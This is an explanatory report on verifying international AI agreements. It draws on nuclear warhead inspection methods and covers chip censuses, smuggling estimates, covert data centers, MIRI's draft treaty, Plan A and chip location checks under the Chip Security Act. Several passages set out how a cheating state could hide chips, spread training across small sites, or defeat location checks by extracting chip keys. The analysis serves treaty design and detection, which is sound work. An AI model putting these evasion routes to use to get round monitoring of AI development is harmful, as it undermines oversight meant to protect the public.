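An information barrier lets inspectors use the spectrum without seeing it. A detector measures the object, a processor inside a closed box compares the result with an agreed standard, and the box lights a green lamp for a match or a red one for a mismatch. The box should then erase the measurement.

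The host fears that the box contains a hidden memory or transmitter that would carry the spectrum out of the building, while the inspector fears a hidden switch that turns on the green lamp whatever is in front of the detector. The host could trigger it with an unusual pattern of background radiation or a flicker in the power supply, and ordinary tests would never set it off. Specialists use "certification" for the host's assurance that nothing leaks and "authentication" for the inspector's assurance that the result is genuine.

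The two demands conflict over who handles the box last. The host will usually insist on a final private examination before the box goes near a weapon, and will not let it leave afterwards because it may have stored secret data. The inspector therefore cannot take apart the device that was actually used on the weapon.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked in the Trilateral Initiative on ways for the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in a secret shape. Their method checked three attributes: that plutonium was present, that it was weapons-grade (less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239), and that its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. American laboratories built prototypes, and Russian scientists at Sarov built another, which they demonstrated to American visitors in 2009. The Russian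 system had an open mode, in which inspectors could see full data from measurements of unclassified sources, and a secure mode, which displayed results only through indicator lamps.

Governments never used the Trilateral system. Tests in open mode showed that the instrument could measure correctly, but they could not rule out a hidden switch that worked only in secure mode. The attributes were also a weak test of a warhead, because a lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the mass threshold would pass whether or not it had ever been part of a weapon.

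Britain and Norway began working on the problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not legally show it weapon designs, so an information barrier that satisfied both would be useful in a wider treaty. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear power dismantling a weapon, British specialists played the inspectors, and a cobalt-60 source stood in for the warhead. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how to let inspectors into a sensitive site without showing them too much.

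The two countries designed their information barrier together from cheap, simple parts, so neither had to accept a finished machine from the other. This dealt with distrust of the design, but they still had to make sure that the device used in an inspection matched it. The exercises also could not show how inspectors would know that the object the host first brought out was a real warhead. Even a perfect chain of seals would prove only that nobody had swapped the object after that point.

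### How two rivals can come to trust one box

Engineers have repeatedly proposed a few remedies. The easiest to analyse is to choose at random among identical devices and take some of them apart.

Suppose the host builds ten boxes. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and five others to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged one box, there is a 10 percent chance that the inspector uses it and a 50 percent chance that the inspector dismantles it. Rigging more boxes lowers the chance that the inspector uses a rigged box without finding another among the five it dismantles, to about 9 percent with two rigged boxes and below half a percent with five. The roles can also be reversed if the inspector builds the boxes and the host fears hidden transmitters, with the host choosing which box to use and which to dismantle. The calculation assumes that dismantling always reveals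 the alteration and that nobody can tamper with the chosen box between selection and use.

Joint custody is meant to protect that second assumption. Each side puts its own seal on the container, or both keep people in the room, so neither can reach the device alone. The first assumption, that dismantling reveals the alteration, is much safer with simple parts. An inspector can trace every connection in a small circuit, but a modern processor has billions of transistors, far too many to check against a design by hand.

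In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton presented an information barrier built around the 6502, a simple processor from 1975 that also ran the Apple II home computer. It has about 3,500 transistors, and hobbyists had already photographed and mapped the circuit. The chip's age was also a safeguard, because nobody making processors in the 1970s had a reason to plant a back door for a future warhead inspection. The prototype worked on laboratory radiation sources. It still needed a detector and other electronics that both sides would have to trust, and an inspector would have to make sure that a supposedly old chip was not a recent forgery.

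### Measurements that never record the secret

Another group tried to do away with the secret data altogether. In 2014 Glaser, the physicist Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Their method sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead onto a set of detectors. Where the beam meets a lot of material, fewer neutrons get through, so the counts would normally form a secret image. Before the inspection, however, the host privately loads each detector with the complement of the count it expects. If a genuine warhead adds *n* counts at some position, the host starts that detector at *N* − *n*, and after the measurement:

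(*N* − *n*) + *n* = *N*

With a genuine warhead, every detector shows the same total, apart from random variation, so the image is blank. The variation reveals nothing about the warhead either, because when two independent random counts of this type have averages *N* − *n* and *n*, the distribution of their sum depends only on *N*. A fake warhead adds the wrong counts, which leaves a visible pattern.

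The host might still try to load the detectors to match a fake. The inspector therefore also has a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. A set loaded to match a fake has an even chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, where the mismatch would reveal the fraud. Over five rounds, a cheating host would be caught about 97 percent of the time. The same reasoning gives the probability of detecting Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary.

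Goldston, Glaser and colleagues tested the principle in 2016 on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. Their detectors were tubes of gel in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, so they had no electronics to tamper with. A group at MIT developed a related method that uses gamma rays and places a foil of secret composition between the object and the detector. The recorded data depend on both the warhead and the foil, so an inspector who does not know the foil's composition cannot separate their effects. In a 2018 experiment with stand-ins made partly of depleted uranium, the method could distinguish a matching object from one with a substituted metal.

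Neither experiment used a real warhead. With the neutron method, a badly loaded or slightly misaligned detector would reveal part of the image it was meant to hide, so the host must prepare it correctly every time. Both methods also depend on the reference warhead being genuine. An inspector might take one from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, reasoning that a state is unlikely to deploy fakes. The inspector would then need unbroken custody of the warhead from the missile to the test room.

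### Where the comparison with data centers fails

The same remedies appear in plans for AI inspections. Cankaya wants the smallest possible security-critical devices, random inspection of the simple analog parts, and guards or cameras to prevent tampering. He trusts inspection of a shared device less than the warhead engineers did. His scheme assumes that each side distrusts any chip it did not make, even after inspecting it, so devices from different supply chains repeat the same calculation and the parties compare the results.

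He has good reason to avoid a single trusted chip. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, more than 20 million times as many as the 6502. The 6502 is also too slow to do the H100's work. At about a million steps a second, it would need more than 60 years to repeat what an H100 can do in one second, even if each step completed one H100 operation. Simple electronics can fingerprint data or compare two results, but rerunning an AI workload requires fast, complicated chips.

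Limiting how much an inspection device can output protects a model's weights well, because they contain so much data, but it protects the ideas behind them badly. A gamma spectrum consists of perhaps a few thousand numbers, while the 500-billion-weight model from the sample rule takes up about a trillion bytes at two bytes per weight. Suppose a rigged device answered two million yes-or-no questions a day and could choose its answers freely, leaking one bit each time. It would need about 11,000 years to leak the weights, but less than an hour to leak a thousand-word description of a new training method.

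Data centers have one advantage over warheads because their evidence is digital. A Prover can commit to a record by handing over its hash, and a Verifier can have the job run again, neither of which is possible with a warhead. An AI inspector still faces a version of the Norwegian problem, because a faithful check of a record is of little use if the record does not describe what the chips did.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses Votkinsk as one model for AI inspections and gives several reasons why it may not carry over. An SS-20 was illegal wherever inspectors found it, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The paper also estimates that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, and inspection rules would have to keep up. The INF governments took two years to agree on how to X-ray one stage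 of one missile. If a data-center agreement left decisions about equipment until after signature, the first design might be out of date before anyone installed it.

Finally, the inspectors at Votkinsk knew where to stand because the plant's only rail line and only road out went through a single portal. Every missile assembled there had to pass them, but they could learn nothing about missiles assembled elsewhere.

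## Counting AI chips and searching for undeclared ones

AI chips are made in a small number of factories, where an inspectorate could count them and then track them to the data centers that use them. This requires less new technology than any other check on an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that physical inspections could start immediately if governments let inspectors into their data centers, while most of the other mechanisms they examined need years of research first. A count would address the last of the four claims behind the sample rule, that no large cluster is missing from the declarations, but it would not show what the chips compute.

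Inspectors could start by looking for secret data centers rather than tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both but expect tracking chips to be more reliable, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a covert data center may be hard to spot. Developers are also learning to make many data centers work as one, so no single building has to be conspicuous.

### Following a chip from the factory

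A census would start with company records. A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit, called dies, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A packaging plant cuts out the good dies and joins them to stacks of fast memory. Other companies mount the packaged chips on boards, build the boards into servers and sell them. Each company keeps its own books, so the Verifier has several counts of the same goods. If a chip design uses six stacks of memory and the memory makers have delivered six million stacks for that design, the packaging plant should have made about a million chips. To hide 100,000 of them in these records, the Prover would have to falsify the books of several firms consistently, and some of the firms may be abroad.

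Each state would then declare its stock, listing every site with the number, type and serial numbers of its chips. The list should also name the owner, because a chip's location may not show who controls it. Under US export controls, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries were able to buy restricted chips without a license. According to a June 2026 policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, nobody knows exactly how many chips were bought this way, but orders to Southeast Asia, where many of the subsidiaries are, had surged over the previous year (FDD 2026). A register that recorded only the country would count those chips as Malaysian or Thai, even if a company in Beijing decided what they ran.

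Next, inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the sales records. The serial numbers matter because a count alone can include the same chips twice. A Prover who has diverted a thousand chips from one site could truck in a thousand from another the night before a visit. Inspectors would catch this if they recorded every serial number or visited both sites on the same day. But printed labels are easy to copy, so inspectors would also have to open some of the servers and preferably have each chip identify itself electronically.

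After the first count, inspectors would need to make sure that the chips stay where they are. They could put seals on server cases and rack doors to show whether anyone had opened them, and point cameras at the exits and loading docks. These cameras would record little that the operator needs to keep secret. Repairs are harder to handle because technicians have to break seals to replace failed chips. If 5 percent of a stock of 10 million chips failed each year, half a million would leave their racks legitimately, and a Prover could pass off working chips as broken ones. The operator would therefore have to keep every failed chip until an inspector had checked its number and watched its destruction.

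On repeat visits, inspectors can check a random sample of chips. Suppose a site has declared 20,000 chips and the operator has removed 1,000 of them from inside closed servers. An inspector who opens the cases of 100 chips chosen at random has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has removed only 100, the chance falls to about 39 percent. Small removals from many sites are therefore harder to detect than one large removal, unless cameras and seals reveal that chips are being taken out.

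Tracking new chips requires permanent inspection at the factories, where inspectors would count wafers, good dies and scrap, and confirm that finished chips went only to registered sites. Scrap needs as much attention as finished chips, since a factory that discards a third of its dies could slightly overstate its waste and keep the difference. Most of these factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which neither China nor most other governments recognise as a state. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty in Taiwan, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits the IAEA to its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

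### What remains after the count

The census produces a balance like the one that nuclear inspectors draw up for plutonium:

unaccounted for = made − destroyed − declared

Suppose company records show that factories have made 10.6 million AI chips, inspectors have confirmed that 500,000 were destroyed, and states have declared 10 million. That leaves 100,000 unaccounted for. For a single country, the Verifier also has to add imports and subtract exports, and smuggling makes both figures less certain.

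In principle, chips are easier to account for than plutonium because each chip is a separate object with an identifying number, so inspectors can count them. Plutonium sticks to pipes, and inspectors can only measure it. But chip records contain mistakes, and some firms keep them badly or went out of business years ago. A 1 percent error in a stock of 10 million leaves 100,000 chips unaccounted for. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, those chips could exceed the sample rule's limit of 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

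A balance of zero would not rule out hidden chips either, because if the production figure is 1 percent too low, 100,000 chips could be missing from the count. To rule out a forbidden run lasting a year, the Verifier would have to account for all but about 3,200 chips, or 0.03 percent of the stock. Large companies may manage that for chips they still make. It looks infeasible for chips sold over several years through distributors in dozens of countries, so the census has to be combined with a search for places where missing chips could be running.

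Chip accounting has already failed on a large scale at the factory. Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, bought more than two million advanced dies from TSMC through shell companies, according to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. TSMC counted the dies correctly but misidentified the customer. The US government later introduced a rule requiring chip factories to investigate who their buyers are.

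Huawei stored many of these dies and packaged them later. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, this "die bank" sustained Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025. A census that began with finished chips would have missed the stored dies. Bare dies are also easy to hide. If each measures eight square centimeters and is 0.8 millimeters thick, two million of them take up about 1.3 cubic meters. They cannot do useful work until someone packages them with memory, so the memory makers and packaging plants are the best places to detect them. Stockpiles make counting harder even there. Huawei had almost six months' warning of American controls on fast memory in 2024 and bought a year's supply.

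China can also make dies at home. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, could produce millions of Ascend dies a month with at most 20,000 wafers, less than half of its advanced capacity. A balance for China would therefore depend on inspectors inside SMIC's plants, and nobody outside has a complete record of what those plants have already made.

### Smuggled chips and the opening balance

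Smuggling has made the opening figure for China very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so one newer chip may count as several. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. The lower end is firmer because indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

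An earlier, even less precise estimate put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It comes from a June 2025 working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, as reported in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Smugglers often used simple methods, such as setting up shell companies abroad and labelling shipments as tea or toys, according to sellers who spoke to journalists (CNAS 2025). One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s (CNAS 2025). In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, described still-active smuggling routes through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia, and traced the ownership of a chip importer worth $4.6 billion.

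These figures do not show how well a treaty would work, because export controls are an American policy that China never agreed to and has no duty to help enforce. Most of the smuggled chips presumably run in ordinary commercial data centers, and China could declare them under an agreement. But the United States could not tell whether the declaration was complete. If China declared 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, Epoch's range would be consistent both with that being all of them and with China hiding another 1.3 million. Those 1.3 million could reach the sample limit in less than a day.

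China would have fewer doubts about American purchases, because NVIDIA and TSMC sell openly to American companies, but it would have to trust records kept by American firms and their suppliers. A shared register of new sales, begun before any agreement, would at least keep the initial count of chips from becoming less accurate. IFP has recommended a one-sided version, in which the US Commerce Department would track where American chips are sold.

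### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed legal text so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt development, possibly for decades, though they concede that there is no political will for it at present.

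The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the sample limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval and monitoring. Further training of existing models may not exceed 10^23 operations. Before a monitored run starts, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and they may not remove any data or storage devices.

Limits this low require very close control of chips. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed this limit. Under the draft, chips in different places also count as one cluster if fast links join them or if they work together on a job.

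The coalition would find existing chips by combining sales records and mandatory reports with police work, intelligence, power monitoring and tips from whistleblowers. It would then move them to monitored sites and track new production. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary registration would not be enough, since some owners would refuse and each government would assume that the other was hiding chips. Security features inside the chips cannot replace the search either, because an owner whose location is unknown could decline to install the software.

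Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. If they still could not establish that a set of chips was doing only permitted work, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off. Verification would then be much easier, since an inspector needs only a power meter and a seal to confirm that a machine is idle. The prospect of a shutdown also gives the operator a reason to cooperate with less drastic checks. But a switched-off data center earns nothing, and the owner could restart it on the day its government left the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this second problem. They think that if states dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft keeps the hardware so that existing AI services can continue to run.

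The 16-chip limit works reasonably well against a single violator. At the report's usual rate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. They would pass 10^22, the threshold where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about a week, and 10^23 in 72 days. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the rule on existing models within three months, and only the ban on larger new models would be safe from it.

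Challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit an undeclared site at short notice, would be very important for finding undeclared chips. The draft models them on the Chemical Weapons Convention and has an Executive Council approve them. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and its proactive decisions would need consensus. If that requirement covers challenge inspections, either government could block a search of its own territory, which would raise the same dispute over vetoes as in 1958.

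### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a proposal that permits much more AI. It is a year-by-year scenario, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. The scenario assumes that the American government makes consistently good decisions, while other countries act in their own interest and cheat when it benefits them. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the political part to a fairy tale.

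*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes an inspection regime in which the two governments take joint control of new chips at the factories, find the chips that already exist, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers called "whitesites". Each side's auditors can install and check monitoring equipment at these sites. Companies continue to train and sell models there, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and expects the monitoring equipment to take one to two years to develop.

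Neither number comes from a test. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of Plan A's text and has recommended grants to organisations that are building the equipment, so he is well informed but not independent. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect data-center verification to take a few years of serious effort, a somewhat longer timeline but of the same order. *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* reports that work on one component, converting existing clusters so that they can run models but not train them, is only partly under way.

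Plan A's analysis of covert projects estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone discovers the program. The estimate assumes that the Chinese government starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. One branch of the scenario assumes a hidden program of about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million.

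These percentages are shares of the world's compute, so they can't be applied directly to one country's. Alexander writes that Washington could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were in whitesites. But if China owned a tenth of the world's compute, a hidden 1.4 percent of the world's total would be 14 percent of China's. Coverage would then be 98.6 percent for the world but only 86 percent for China.

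Under the sample rule, such a program would be a disaster, since half a million H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in less than two and a half days. Plan A focuses mainly on relative speed, so it tolerates such a program. It argues that compute is a principal driver of AI progress, so a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would fall far behind a monitored industry with hundreds of times as many. Plan A estimates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. By then, the monitored projects should have much better AI and safeguards of their own.

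MIRI's team disagrees, arguing that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If 100,000 chips are enough to build something catastrophic, they are dangerous even if other people have 200 million. Under MIRI's halt, nobody would be openly advancing AI, so a small secret program could gain a lead that it could never gain under Plan A. A chip census that is adequate for Plan A could therefore be far too incomplete for MIRI's halt.

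Better algorithms could undermine Plan A's calculation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might discover a learning method efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous, and wanted restrictions on what researchers may publish. Defenders replied that Plan A already tries to slow such research, and that most past gains in efficiency depended on large amounts of compute. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, pointed out that restricting publication would be less effective if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, because both governments would learn of the discovery and could use it on hidden chips.

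Plan A also creates a different risk by letting the monitored stock of chips grow very large. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the speed of AI development, calls the extra compute "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, governments could immediately use all of it in a race to develop AI.

### Looking for a building that nobody declared

When the census leaves some chips unaccounted for, the Verifier needs evidence of where they might be. Large clusters produce a good deal of it. If an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a site with 100,000 of them would draw 140 megawatts. That requires a substantial power connection, and nearly all of the electricity becomes heat. Commercial satellites can photograph the construction, substations and rows of cooling equipment, and heat-sensing cameras can show that an apparently empty warehouse is warm.

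The evidence weakens quickly as the site shrinks. An operator could break the sample rule in a year with 3,200 chips, which would draw about 4.5 megawatts, no more than many factories do. The operator could put them inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, or release their heat into a river. Electricity records would help if inspectors could compare a building's consumption with its stated business. But the host government controls those records, and a site with its own gas generators would not appear in them.

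Investigators already find a great deal in public sources. According to George Washington University's account of a report on China's digital infrastructure, China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by the middle of 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analysed thousands of Chinese military purchasing documents published over three years and found that the armed forces were acquiring advanced American chips. Some owners disclose their chip holdings themselves. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that the founder of High-Flyer, the investment fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer that the fund had gone from a single AI chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019.

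All of this evidence comes from people who were not trying very hard to hide. A military that publishes tenders today could stop once an agreement made them incriminating. Nobody has measured how often satellites and purchasing records would expose a data center that a major state was determined to hide, so any detection rate for such a site is a guess. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably do not exist yet, and they see this as a reason to act soon. A state that builds a secret site after inspections begin must move chips, transformers and workers while others are watching.

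Inspectors can also learn about undeclared chips from people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. An electrician who connected an unlisted server hall could give inspectors its address without knowing anything about AI. But legal protection means little to whistleblowers if their employer is a government that can imprison their families. *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* lists reliable lie detectors among the technologies it would be good to speed up, but also notes that they have drawbacks.

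Several weak detection methods can together make discovery likely. If satellites, power records, purchases, informants and intelligence each had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a site, it would escape all five only 17 percent of the time. The chances are probably not independent, because a government that hides a site carefully from one method will do the same for the others. Searching for longer helps more, since a site with a 20 percent chance of discovery each year has an 89 percent chance of being found within ten years. This makes detection more useful under Plan A, where a hidden project needs more than a decade, than against a violation that takes three months.

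### Training across many small sites

A Prover could try to escape both the census and the satellites by dividing its chips among many small sites. Fifty sites with 2,000 chips each would hold the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, and each site would draw less than three megawatts. Whether the sites could train one model together depends on how often they have to exchange data.

In ordinary training, each chip works on different data, and the chips then combine their adjustments to the weights. For the 500-billion-weight model of the earlier examples, one set of adjustments is about a trillion bytes, which takes 320 seconds to send over a connection of 25 gigabits a second. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites have to exchange adjustments after each one, they will spend almost all their time waiting. But engineers can let each site train alone for a while and combine the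 results less often. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites would compute for 5,000 seconds and wait for 320, a loss of about 6 percent. The actual loss is larger, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges and each step then improves the combined model less.

Decentralised training has so far worked only at a small scale. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run has reached about 0.1 percent of the size of a leading model's training run, and it used specialised AI chips in different places. The post also cites Plan A's estimate that a government would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and personal computers to train one leading model on them, which it could hardly do in secret.

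The evidence is reassuring about the largest models but much less so about low limits on training. Eight clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $4 million and, linked together, could exceed 10^24 operations in 90 days, plus any time lost to slow connections. MIRI's draft would treat the eight as one illegal cluster but give inspectors no routine reason to visit any of them. Scher and Thiergart draw a similar conclusion for larger sites. If an agreement bans big training runs, they expect cheats to spread the work out, so inspectors may have to monitor data centers with a few thousand chips that would not matter in an open race. They also suggest restricting the connections, leaving enough capacity to answer users' prompts but too little to exchange training adjustments.

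### Privacy and the size of the smallest cluster

Lowering the minimum amount of computing hardware that inspectors monitor brings more people under observation. Critics object that a register of chips amounts to mass surveillance, since a government that knows where every powerful computer is could then control who uses one.

In reply, Astral Codex Ten compares the rules to those for controlled drugs. Governments can track these drugs from the factory to the pharmacy without monitoring everyone who takes them, and a chip register would likewise deal mostly with manufacturers, dealers and data-center companies. Few individuals own hardware that the rules would cover. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly for this reason, and set the connection speed in their definition higher than is usual outside data centers.

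Scher and colleagues admit that centralised chips and monitored training could serve an authoritarian government. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries, and note that states already inspect nuclear plants and license sensitive exports. Their main argument is that having no agreement would be worse. They expect that a company would then build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely and close.

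The comparison with drugs holds as long as dangerous training needs rare equipment. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to a single H100 within about two and a half years to give the same protection, and would later have to cover home computers. They call monitoring such computers morally undesirable and doubt it would be possible.

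They would prevent this by restricting research into better algorithms, which means checking on people. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would interview these researchers, gather intelligence on them and encourage their colleagues to report violations. These measures would be far more intrusive for the researchers than a list of chip serial numbers.

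## Location checks and other functions built into AI chips

Inspectors who keep a register of AI chips have to open servers and read serial numbers. They could do this less often if each chip could prove its identity and rough location over a network. Recent data-center chips already contain the electronics for this, and the United States is close to requiring some kind of security check on the chips it exports. More ambitious designs would also record what a chip computes, or block work that an agreement forbids.

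### Location by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the sender can be. The Verifier sets up a computer, called a landmark server, at a known location it controls. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server checks the signature against a public list of chip identities. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

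Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal then spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way. In a millisecond, light covers about 200 kilometers through glass fiber and 300 kilometers through air:

by fiber: 5 × 200 = 1,000 km

at the full speed of light: 5 × 300 = 1,500 km

The second figure is safer because a Prover could send the reply by radio. Both figures are upper limits on the distance. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. Each millisecond of delay that the Verifier cannot explain adds 150 kilometers to the radius.

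The method works best for ruling places out. In a case study from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a chip that answers a server in Fukuoka, in southern Japan, within 5 milliseconds cannot be in Shanghai, because Shanghai is about 870 kilometers away. With several landmarks, the Verifier can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, earlier research found that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

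Estimates of the accuracy of location checks vary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives about 50. Both groups support the bill that would promote such checks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of light, a 20-mile error corresponds to about a fifth of a millisecond of round-trip time.

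An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, which distorts any estimate that treats each delay as a true distance. But replies cannot arrive sooner than physics allows, so a distant chip can seem close only if some device near the landmark can sign with the chip's key. The check is therefore only as secure as the key, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by measurable characteristics of its hardware instead. Their method identified up to 100 percent of chips correctly in small tests, but under a treaty it would have to distinguish millions of chips, some of them several years old.

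Locating a chip to within 50 miles is usually enough to tell export officials which country it is in. This is much less useful to a treaty inspector, because a Prover could move chips from a declared site to a secret one across town. The Verifier could put a landmark inside the declared data center, so that a reply within 20 microseconds would place the chip within 3 kilometers. Computing an ordinary signature takes longer than 20 microseconds, so the chip might need a special circuit for fast replies.

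A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond to a location check, so a smuggler has a strong reason to disconnect it. In practice, the check would produce a list of chips that had stopped responding, and the owners would have to show those chips to inspectors. If one in a thousand of 10 million declared chips were offline for innocent reasons, the list would include those 10,000 chips.

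### The Chip Security Act

The American bill on this subject, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that this was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, but has passed one every year for half a century.

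*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is a version of the bill offered in June, and the final text may differ. This version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A location check by signal delay would qualify, and so would periodic audits at the customer's site or periodic statements by a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The bill could therefore become law without putting a location function on every exported chip.

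The text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, or a function that disables chips outside an approved area, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes the bill as explicitly forbidding kill switches. Huizenga's wording is weaker because it does not ban any of these functions, and a foreign government that already suspects American chips will notice the difference.

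The semiconductor industry's trade association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA belongs to the association. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's own representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he did not expect the change to take much work. (Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip.)

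The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, enough for ten employees. That is cheap, but ten people could not inspect many data centers, so the system would rely heavily on what companies report.

The bill would help treaty inspectors only indirectly. It allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) wants the record made compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, and advance notice would give a dishonest owner time to move chips. A larger obstacle is that Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States. China would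 learn nothing about American data centers from it, so a treaty would need a reciprocal arrangement.

### NVIDIA's software and the reaction in China

In December 2025 NVIDIA privately demonstrated its own location feature, which estimated a chip's position from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The company described the wider service, now called Fleet Intelligence, as optional software that customers could install, mainly to spot faults and save power.

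On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. These customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by the US export control agency. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center chips, a figure no outsider has checked. Voltgrid News noted that NVIDIA gave no starting date and did not say which chip models the requirement covers or what would happen to a company that refused.

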